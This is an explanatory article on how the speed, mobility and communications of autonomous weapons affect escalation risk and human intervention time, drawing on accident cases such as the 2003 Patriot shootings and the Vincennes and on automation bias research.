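# How speed, mobility and communications affect the risk that autonomous weapons escalate a conflict

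## Autonomous weapons, escalation and strategic stability

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The wording goes back to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes. The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on its shape or how sophisticated its software is. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, many military drones leave the decision to attack to a person, and some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

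Militaries have two main reasons to want autonomous weapons, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a think tank in Washington. Software reacts faster than people do, and a weapon that needs no instructions can keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio link. The same two properties worry people who study how wars start, because a weapon that acts quickly and out of contact can attack the wrong target before anyone notices, and the state it hits may respond as if someone had ordered the attack. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules, and for most of that time they focused on law and ethics. Altmann and Sauer complained in 2017 that the effect on stability between states had received little systematic attention.

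### Three kinds of human control

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts weapons by what a person can do while the machine is working.

A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, meaning that it attacks only targets a person has selected or approved. Scharre's example is HARM, an American missile that homes in on the emissions of an enemy radar after a person has chosen that radar as the target.

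A supervised, or "human on the loop", autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a gun that warships carry against anti-ship missiles, is one example. Once the crew switches it on, it fires without further approval at incoming objects that match its stored signatures, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The gun cannot go looking for targets, and operators are always present to take over, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*. CNAS notes that operators can physically disable a defence of this type if it does not respond to their commands.

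With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the weapon and correct it in time. Scharre's example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, meaning a single-use flying weapon that can circle an area in search of a target before striking. Harpy attacks radars, as the HARM missile does, and the two could in principle share a sensor and targeting software. They differ in that nobody chooses the particular radar Harpy will attack.

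Phalanx and Harpy are both autonomous weapons by the definition above. Altmann and Sauer would call Phalanx "automatic", because it repeats pre-programmed actions in a fairly structured setting, though they concede a considerable grey area. At the other extreme, UNIDIR records the claim that a landmine is an autonomous weapon. The broader definition used here is more useful for judging escalation, because a government that has just lost a ship will care about who sank it and why, and hardly at all about whether the software could learn.

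The danger is an unintended engagement, in which the weapon attacks a person or object that its operators did not intend to attack. According to Scharre, such an attack can kill friendly troops or civilians, or cause escalation in a crisis.

### How a conflict escalates

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including the step from peace to war. Strategists distinguish vertical escalation, towards greater violence, from horizontal escalation, into new places or new kinds of operation. The Forge, a publication of Australia's defence department, cites the political scientist Richard Smoke's idea that conflicts escalate when one side crosses a limit that both had recognised. The size of the act matters less than the limit it crosses. Shooting down a piloted aircraft may take the same missile as shooting down a drone, but it crosses a different limit.

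States often escalate on purpose. On 10 February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel destroyed it and then chose to bomb the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended after Russia intervened.

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes two other routes to escalation, neither of which requires an intention to escalate. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. According to The Forge, Iranian decision-makers expected that destroying an uncrewed aircraft would change little. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less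 than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile installations.

Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody intended. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, working with the automated Aegis air-defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Washington said it was an accident. Iran's leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution later that month, so The Forge goes too far in treating the case as proof that errors escalate. The case does show that the victim may not believe a truthful claim of error, and an owner of autonomous weapons would have to make that claim about software the victim cannot inspect.

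These three incidents illustrate how governments react to losses and mistakes. Because people chose the targets in all three, the incidents provide no direct evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would cause a loss or mistake.

### Strategic stability and its parts

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. The term comes from nuclear strategy, and its definition varies between authors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives a narrow sense, the absence of incentives for a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broad one, the absence of any military conflict between nuclear-armed states. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) accepts that a stable relationship can still end in war if one side wants it, but not in a war that starts because one side fears the other will strike first.

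Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns incentives to attack, or to attack quickly, during a crisis. Altmann and Sauer illustrate it with Cold War missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so the side that fired first stood to gain. A side that feared losing its missiles therefore had reason to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived 10 to 30 minutes later. A false alarm is most dangerous under those conditions. In 1983 the Soviet Oko early-warning system falsely showed an incoming American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack.

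Arms-race stability concerns how one side's deployments affect the other's. A deployment is destabilising if it is likely to provoke a counter-deployment, which then provokes another. Missile defence is a standard Cold War example. Interceptors on one side gave the other a reason to build more warheads, and the superpowers agreed to limit interceptors.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines can provide this capability if an enemy cannot find them. The Soviet Union also built a retaliation system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. Accounts conflict, but according to most, the system would detect a nuclear attack and then look for a response from the General Staff. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. *Out of the Loop Again* reports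 that optimists about such automation believe guaranteed retaliation strengthens deterrence, while pessimists respond that the system might fail.

Horowitz describes two ways conventional autonomous weapons could affect this nuclear balance. Uncrewed vehicles might track mobile launchers or submarines well enough to make their owner doubt that these weapons would survive an attack. A conventional war fought at machine speed might also persuade a government that it could lose before it had time to think, leading it to adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons. In response to these concerns, he notes that an attacker who knows where a launcher is must still hit it before it moves, and that nuclear planners have always allowed for sudden conventional defeat.

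### Speed, mobility and communications

Discussions of "machine speed" often conflate decision speed with weapon speed. Decision speed is how quickly a weapon goes from detecting something to committing to an attack. Weapon speed is how quickly the weapon, or whatever it fires, then travels to the target.

Fast flight reduces the time defenders have to respond, while fast target selection reduces the time operators have to intervene. For example, defenders who detect a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre per second, have 30 seconds to respond, even if the attackers deliberated for a week before launching it. If a propeller-driven loitering munition selects a target in a tenth of a second, its operators have no chance to review the choice. But if it then flies the last kilometre at 50 metres per second, they have 20 seconds to call off the attack, provided they are watching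 and the munition can still receive orders. In cyberspace, where CNAS sees a particular advantage for autonomy, operators have almost no time to call off an attack after the target is selected.

Horowitz compares AI with hypersonic missiles, which could also make governments feel that war is speeding up. He sees AI as distinctive because its speed is combined with a tendency for people to trust the machine too much and hand their judgement to it. But fast software can give a leader more time to consider a response if it recognises a missile launch sooner and correctly.

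Mobility covers where a weapon can go and its endurance, meaning how long it can keep operating after launch. Phalanx moves only with its ship, while a loitering munition can make errors anywhere it searches. Communications let operators see what a weapon is doing and change it, and link loss is any failure of those communications. UNIDIR observes that weapons improve gradually in these respects, as better guidance lets them work longer without communications and better power sources let them loiter longer.

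Remotely piloted drones depend on links to distant command centres, and RAND (2020), an American research organisation, says these links cause delays. Altmann and Sauer consider removing this delay a clear tactical advantage of autonomous weapons over remotely controlled ones. Designers who want faster weapons therefore have a reason to remove the link, but operators would then lose the chance to correct a mistake.

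Most authors group these factors differently. Horowitz focuses on two characteristics, greater operational speed and reduced human control over battlefield choices, in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk that shares its title with his 2019 article. Scharre's 2016 study comes closer to combining speed, mobility and communications. Its account of damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before it is corrected or stops operating, includes the speed of engagements, the weapon's geographic reach and the delay between a failure and its correction. Communications appear there as one source of the delay. UNIDIR places "Communications and connectivity", "Mobility" and "Speed" together at the end of its list of 13 characteristics. However, that list is meant for diplomats seeking a definition, and UNIDIR's separate passage on strategic stability covers only the shortening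 time between decision and action, which could lead to a "flash war".

### Why researchers disagree

There is very little historical data on how autonomous weapons affect crises, as Leys acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). Horowitz (2026), writing about AI in the nuclear domain, thinks the evidence there is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim. Researchers rely instead on models, wargames and accidents involving other machines.

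Scharre's doctoral thesis is the most systematic attempt to weigh the arguments against each other. It examines nine mechanisms by which fully autonomous weapons could affect stability, four of which would strengthen it and five of which would weaken it. The factor he finds most important is whether the weapons increase or decrease human control, which depends on whether they act as their users intend. If they do, political leaders gain control because their instructions reach the battlefield directly, with fewer accidents and no frightened or disobedient subordinates in between. If they do not, the weapons will attack unintended targets, which can widen a crisis or make a war harder to end.

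Scharre tests two theories of accidents to assess how reliable autonomous weapons can be. High-reliability theory holds that a disciplined organisation can run a hazardous system with very few accidents. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. He compares both with more than 25 cases, including the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot air-defence systems, and concludes that normal accident theory fits autonomous weapons better. High reliability is hard to achieve in war because crews get no daily practice under realistic conditions, an enemy is trying to make the system fail, and no person is present to improvise when something new happens.

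Horowitz gives the best reply, although he is writing about nuclear systems. He argues that militaries want their weapons to work and test them strictly, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. This caution should keep the worst designs out of service. It offers less protection against a weapon that has passed every peacetime test, because even a cautious military lacks experience of how the weapon behaves in war.

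Autonomous weapons may make war more likely even if they are reliable. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a game-theoretic study of two major powers in confrontation over a third country, suggests they may do so partly by improving the prospects of success and partly by lowering war's economic cost. Both effects require weapons that perform well. The Forge similarly argues that leaders may take bolder steps when they are not risking their own soldiers' lives.

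Research by Erik Lin-Greenberg points the other way, though The Forge, which reports it, disagrees. He used wargames and surveys to compare responses to the loss of a drone and of a crewed aircraft, and found that the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation. Both findings could be right if there are more incidents but each draws a milder response. The Global Hawk episode is consistent with either finding, since Iran took the risk of shooting down the drone and Washington then called off its strike. The episode could also be explained by the president having had time to change his mind.

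Sacks offers the clearest case for a stabilising effect, which also depends on predictability. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the weapons do this reliably and the approaching side knows it, the blockade works as a tripwire, because both sides know how close a vessel can come before the weapons fire. If the weapons are erratic and the warning has not got through, neither side can predict when they will fire.

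### The order of an assessment

The type of control belongs to the deployment as much as to the weapon. Patriot, for example, has manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic modes. An assessor therefore starts by establishing which mode the operators will use on the planned mission and what the weapon may attack there, and then asks:

1. How much harm could the weapon do before a person corrects it or it stops operating?
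2. Do its decision speed and its weapon speed leave a person time to notice a failure and intervene?
3. Where can it go, for how long, and whose forces, borders or nuclear systems lie within that reach?
4. Can its operators still reach it there, and what will it do if they cannot?
5. How might it interact with an opponent's autonomous weapons?
6. Which limits and safeguards would reduce the danger, and what would they cost in military usefulness?

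The first question asks what is at stake, and the next three provide the quantities needed to answer it properly. The fifth considers the opponent, because a weapon that is acceptable on its own may not be acceptable when it encounters another. Safeguards come last because a time limit, a boundary and a better radio each fix a different problem.

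## How much harm is possible before a person can stop it

Scharre divides the risk of an autonomous weapon into two parts, the probability that it stops behaving as its operators intend and the damage it could do if that happens.

A weapon's damage potential depends first on its inherent hazard, the harm it can do by performing its task wrongly. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars. Damage potential also depends on how many attacks the weapon can make per minute, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and its intervention time, which is the time from the start of a failure until a person's correction takes effect. A bomber with intercontinental range and 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone armed with a pistol, even if both are fully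 autonomous.

A person watching an autonomous weapon can reduce the damage from a fault but not eliminate it. Operators often learn of the fault only when the weapon attacks something it should not have, so they mainly prevent further wrong attacks.

### The same seeker in four weapons

To separate these factors, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous. Suppose all four use the same seeker and software, and a fault makes the software mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

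| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong attacks possible before a person decides again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM | To attack a particular radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | To search an area for radars | Over 2.5 hours | One for each munition in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone | To approve each radar the drone reports | 8 to 24 hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | To send the drone out | 8 to 24 hours | One for each missile on board |

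The fault matters least in HARM. A friendly radar would have to be inside the small area that the seeker covers during a flight of a few minutes for the missile to hit it. If the missile hit the wrong radar, the crew could choose not to fire another.

Harpy stays in the air more than thirty times as long and searches a wide area, so it is more likely to come across something it will mistake for a target. But each Harpy can be used only once, so it can make only one wrong attack. The operators can stop launching Harpies once they learn of the fault, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. If they launched ten before learning of the first mistake, all ten could attack the wrong target.

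Long endurance is dangerous mainly when a drone can also attack without a person's approval. The semi-autonomous drone can fly for as long as the fully autonomous one, but it sends the location of each radar, perhaps with an image, to a controller who must approve the attack. A mistaken approval therefore releases only one missile, whereas the fully autonomous drone can go on attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

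Before launch, a HARM crew can also check whether the chosen radar stands among houses, whereas Harpy's operators can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars somewhere in the area.

### Faults shared by identical weapons

Identical weapons usually run identical software, so any fault in one is shared by the rest. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. He cites a software industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and says rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. Even at the lower rates, that would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors in every aircraft, although most would probably never matter.

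Some software errors stay hidden until the same conditions trigger them in every copy. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Identical weapons can also make the same mistake about the same object. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives an example in which a munition mistakes 10% of the harmless objects it meets for targets. The error rate is 5% for some kinds of object and 20% for others. If one munition has mistaken an object for a target, that object is probably one of the more confusing kinds, and a second munition has a 14.5% chance of repeating the mistake. A rule that two munitions must agree before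 attacking would therefore lead to attacks on 1.45% of harmless objects, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A fault like the F-22's would be much worse, because the second weapon would fail whenever the first did.

Scharre thinks people offer some protection against mass failure because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. His evidence suggests that this protection is weaker when the soldiers all rely on the same machine. After American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army investigation criticised a culture among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question".

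### A rough estimate of wrong attacks

The following formula is this reference's own. It turns most of the factors above into a rough count of wrong attacks, on the assumption that the weapon has already begun to fail:

**Wrong attacks = k × min(M, rT, ρWvT)**

Here "min" means the smallest of the three quantities in the brackets, and the symbols stand for:

- k: the number of weapons in operation that share the fault
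- M: the number of shots each weapon carries
- r: the number of attacks each weapon can make per unit of time
- T: the intervention time, or the weapon's remaining endurance if that is shorter
- ρ: the number of objects per square kilometre that the weapon would wrongly match to its target description
- W: the width of the strip it searches
- v: its speed over the ground

The number of wrong attacks a weapon can make is limited by how many shots it has, how much time it has to attack, and how many objects it could wrongly attack in the area it searches. That area is the width of the strip it scans multiplied by its speed and the time it spends searching.

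The last of these limits follows Jacques, who calculates the expected number of false attacks by multiplying a rate per square kilometre, ρ, by the area searched. The rate combines the density of confusing objects with the probability that the software mistakes one for a target. Because that density varies by location, an assessor cannot take ρ from a weapon's specification. Jacques expects a much lower rate for a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one searching for a command van near a highway intersection. Flight tests can measure how often the software makes mistakes, but someone still has to estimate how many confusing objects are in the planned search area.

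A hypothetical drone carries four missiles, can make one attack a minute, and searches a strip 10 km wide at 200 km/h, so it covers 2,000 square kilometres an hour. If ρ is 0.01, or one wrong match in every 100 square kilometres, the drone would make 20 wrong matches an hour. Jacques ran his simulations with rates between 0.005 and 0.05, which he chose for the model and did not measure on a real weapon.

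| Intervention time | Shots carried (M) | Attacks it has time for (rT) | Wrong objects found (ρWvT) | Wrong attacks per drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 4 | 120 | 40 | 4 |
| 1.5 minutes | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ten drones with the same fault would make 40 wrong attacks in the first case and five in the second. The 0.5 per drone is an average. If the wrong objects are scattered at random, a single drone has about a 39% chance of making at least one wrong attack in those 90 seconds.

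The drone finds four wrong objects in 12 minutes. A correction that takes an hour is hardly better than one that takes two, because the drone has probably fired everything it has within the first hour. Below 12 minutes, each minute saved prevents about one wrong attack for every three drones. An assessor can use this threshold to judge whether a faster means of intervention is worth paying for.

The formula is crude in several ways:

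- It starts the clock when the fault appears. If operators can discover the fault only from a wrong attack, and need 1.5 minutes after that, they should add the first attack and expect about 1.5 per drone, not 0.5.
- It is a little too high near the threshold. With randomly scattered objects, a drone left alone for 12 minutes would make about 3.2 wrong attacks on average, because some drones would find fewer than four objects.
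- It assumes that the drone keeps searching new ground and spends no missiles on real targets.
- It counts attacks and leaves out inherent hazard, so the assessor must still ask how much harm each attack would do.

For a single-use munition, M is 1, so it is useful to estimate how likely that one attack is to be wrong. If a munition searches 50 square kilometres and finds no real target, the chance that it attacks something harmless is between 22% and 92%, based on the range of rates that Jacques used.

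### How likely a failure is

The estimate does not measure how often such faults occur, and researchers disagree about how far good management can reduce them. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, attributes normal accidents to systems whose parts can interact in more ways than anyone can foresee and in which one failure can lead to the next too quickly for people to step in.

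Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how this happens. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

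Intervention time can thus be long even when trained people are present and in full contact with the machine. Weapons can be easier to stop than reactors, because a reactor core stays hot after the operators shut it down, while the crew of a gun or missile battery can often switch it off without knowing what is wrong. However, a battery that is switched off cannot stop a real attack.

The safety record of the US Navy's submarines supports high-reliability theory. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre accepts that the programme worked but doubts that many countries could apply its standards to all their autonomous weapons. For example, Russian and Soviet submarines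 have had far more accidents.

The two Patriot shootings of 2003 support different sides of this argument. In the first, on 24 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The electronic friend-or-foe system, which should have marked the aircraft as friendly, did not work. The operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. The Army already knew from training exercises that the friend-or-foe system performed badly, so better management could have prevented this accident.

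The second shooting looks more like a normal accident. Since the first accident, commanders had kept the Patriot batteries on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April a battery gave a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. It fired, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 flying nearby and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

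People stopped the firing after each mistake. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could observe or halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is a reasonable inference, particularly for the error that killed the Tornado's crew, because other batteries could have repeated it. The second accident was so unusual that it probably would not have recurred even if nobody had intervened.

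A more recent case shows how hard it is to keep an organisation reliable in war. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, a sister ship of the *Vincennes*, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missing the other. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the friend-or-foe system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The U.S. Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser.

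This accident closely resembles the loss of the Tornado 21 years earlier, and both involved a faulty friend-or-foe system. Defenders of high-reliability theory can fairly say that the Navy could have avoided the later accident by repairing its equipment and training its crews, but the resemblance is a reason to doubt that a military will fix every known fault before it sends a weapon to war. A human crew made the decision in both cases, so neither shows how often autonomous weapons fail.

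Trials of uncrewed vehicles provide more direct evidence, but from immature systems. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes an account of a June 2025 accident in California from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea when an operator on the dock accidentally released the lock on the boat's autonomy software. The software was set to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, so the boat sped off while still tied to the vessel, capsized it, and then headed for the captain in the water. He could not take control, and other crews rescued him about three minutes after the failure began. As is typical of the accidents Perrow describes, neither the tow rope nor the distance rule was dangerous by itself.

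Reuters reported that in another naval test the following month, one drone boat stalled and another hit it while officials were still trying to fix the software. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) collects press reports of crashes by drones from the American company Anduril, and classes them as a hazard because they had caused no direct harm. Militaries hold trials partly to find such faults, and a list of crashes without the number of successful runs cannot show how often a finished weapon would fail.

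Both theories allow that care reduces accidents, but a weapon's remaining failure rate must still be low enough for the number of times it could go wrong. A weapon that wrongly attacked in one of every 10,000 encounters would make 100 wrong attacks in a million encounters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board put the possible encounters between them in the millions. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is a tiny failure rate across millions of encounters but 18% of the system's 11 engagements. Army investigators called that share unacceptable.

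Testing can rarely establish rates this low. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 realistic encounters without a failure. Without such data, organisations rely on judgement. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later. When a manufacturer or a ministry claims a very low failure rate, the assessor should ask how many trials support it and how closely they resembled war.

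### When one wrong attack matters most

The estimate's main weakness as a measure of escalation risk is that it counts all wrong attacks equally. One missile fired at the warship of a state that was not at war could start a war, while four fired at abandoned trucks may have no effect on the conflict.

The definition of ρ covers only objects that the weapon identifies wrongly, so it can also leave out the most dangerous case. In a crisis, a drone might correctly identify a rival's radar and destroy it when its operators wanted no attack. For a patrol before war breaks out, the assessor should therefore include every object the weapon can attack.

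It also helps to split ρ by who owns the objects. Suppose the drone with a two-hour intervention time flies where a nuclear-armed neighbour owns one in 20 of the objects it might wrongly attack. If it makes four wrong attacks, the chance that at least one hits the neighbour is about 19%. Now suppose the drone with a 1.5-minute intervention time patrols the border, where the neighbour owns half of these objects. It makes only 0.5 wrong attacks on average, but its chance of hitting the neighbour is about 22%.

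## Whether speed leaves a person time to intervene

The damage estimate treats intervention time as a single number. To check whether that number is realistic, an assessor can split it into steps, estimate how long each takes, and compare the total with the time available. This time budget has six steps:

- Detection: a sensor picks up an approaching object, or an operator sees the first sign of a fault.
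- Classification: software or a person works out what the object is.
- Understanding: a person grasps what is happening and what the weapon is about to do.
- Decision: that person chooses whether to act.
- Transmission: the order reaches the weapon.
- Effect: the weapon breaks off its attack, or an interceptor reaches its target.

A loitering munition that flies its last kilometre at 50 metres per second leaves its operator 20 seconds to stop it. Suppose the operator needs three seconds to notice that it has begun its dive, eight to recognise the vehicle below as an ambulance, four to decide and two to send the order, and the munition needs two more to pull up. That takes 19 seconds, so the operator saves the ambulance with one second to spare. If the operator is looking at another screen for the first few seconds, the order comes too late.

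These durations are only illustrative. Understanding is often the hardest of the six steps to estimate, because it depends on the person and how tired they are, whereas a manufacturer can measure how long a radio message takes. Scharre lists understanding alongside communications as a source of delay, because a supervisor must first realise that the weapon is behaving wrongly and then work out how to correct it.

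### A ship facing a low-flying missile

Defenders face the same budget when they must decide whether to fire at something coming towards them. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which the missile appears is roughly:

**Distance = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)**

A ship's radar with its antenna 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away, allowing for the way the atmosphere normally bends radar waves. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 31 seconds.

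The crew has less time than this, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile and the ship's equipment adds delays. The table assumes that the interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The equipment delays are also assumptions, and an assessor would replace them with measured values.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
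| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the missile hits the ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Latest time to launch the interceptor | 70 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Radar detects and tracks the missile | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Software classifies it | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Launcher receives the order and fires | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time left for people to understand and decide | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |

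The faster missile flies three times as fast but leaves people less than a tenth as much time to intervene. The equipment takes 15 seconds in both cases, so the whole reduction comes out of the time people have.

A crew that wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. If it needs five seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, its time to think about the slower missile falls from 55 seconds to about 37. A second shot at the faster missile is impossible even with no human delay, because the first interceptor would have to launch before the missile appeared. If four of the slower missiles arrived together, one officer judging them separately would have about 14 seconds for each.

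Extending a ship's radar horizon is easier than speeding up human reactions. Doubling the height of the antenna adds about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and about eight against the faster one. A radar aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship could in principle detect the faster missile from 235 km away, which would give people nearly four minutes instead of five seconds. A small missile may be hard to pick out at that distance, but a crew that receives the aircraft's data could still have more time to decide than one that relies on the ship's own radar.

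Militaries automated missile defences before most other weapons mainly because there is so little time to react to an incoming missile. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that have had autonomous functions for decades. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes Patriot as a system that is automated to provide the speed missile defence needs, but that people can override. Missile defence also looked comparatively safe to automate because nobody is aboard an incoming missile, few other objects fly like one, and the crew is close enough to switch the defence off. These advantages disappear when the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

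When such a defence is automated, the captain still makes a decision, but makes it in advance, allowing the ship to fire at anything that approaches in a certain way for the next hour rather than judging each object. The seconds in the table are then the time in which someone could veto a shot.

### Why supervisors miss errors they have time to correct

A supervisor needs enough time to intervene, but having that time does not guarantee that the supervisor will use it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automation. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon mainly risks approving a wrong target, which is an error of commission, while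 the supervisor of an autonomous weapon mainly risks letting a wrong attack go ahead, which is an error of omission.

More reliable automation can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks and its supervisor catches nine mistakes out of ten, so one attack in 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers then reduce the weapon's error rate to one in 1,000, but the supervisor, who now almost never sees a mistake, catches only one in five. One attack in 1,250 goes wrong, so a tenfold improvement in the weapon has reduced wrong attacks by only a fifth.

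*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports a similar pattern in flight simulators. People flying with very good but imperfect automation tended to miss problems unless the system alerted them, and they trusted it even when their training suggested the aircraft was in danger. Supervisors can also lose the skill to take over, because they seldom practise a task the machine normally does.

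The display also affects whether a person can intervene in time. When the Soviet early-warning system gave its false alarm in 1983, Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system reported its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had detected only flashes of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen reading "flash" would have made automation bias less likely, although the officer would then have needed an extra step to interpret it. A clearer display can therefore help prevent an error but take seconds longer to interpret. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

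Researchers disagree about how strong automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work from their own field. This suggests that trained crews may be less prone to the bias, although the experts in those studies were not in combat.

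People can also run short of time when no missile is approaching. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds, which they used mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. Early reports also said that operators of Israel's Lavender system in Gaza had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports "likely incorrect" and say that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On either account, the limit came from the organisation and not from the speed of a weapon, so an assessor should ask how many decisions each operator must make in an hour.

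### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The two Patriot shootings of 2003 are the best-known examples of supervision failing in this way. Horowitz and colleagues write that people kept the final decision to fire in both. That fits the loss of the Tornado, but fits the loss of the F/A-18 less well if the operator did not realise that the battery was in automatic mode. In that case nobody decided to fire, and more time would not have helped.

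In 2004 the Army asked its research laboratory to look into the shootings. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the general in charge of air defence worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation". The team spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Army researchers later concluded that the operators had in effect handed responsibility for control to the machine.

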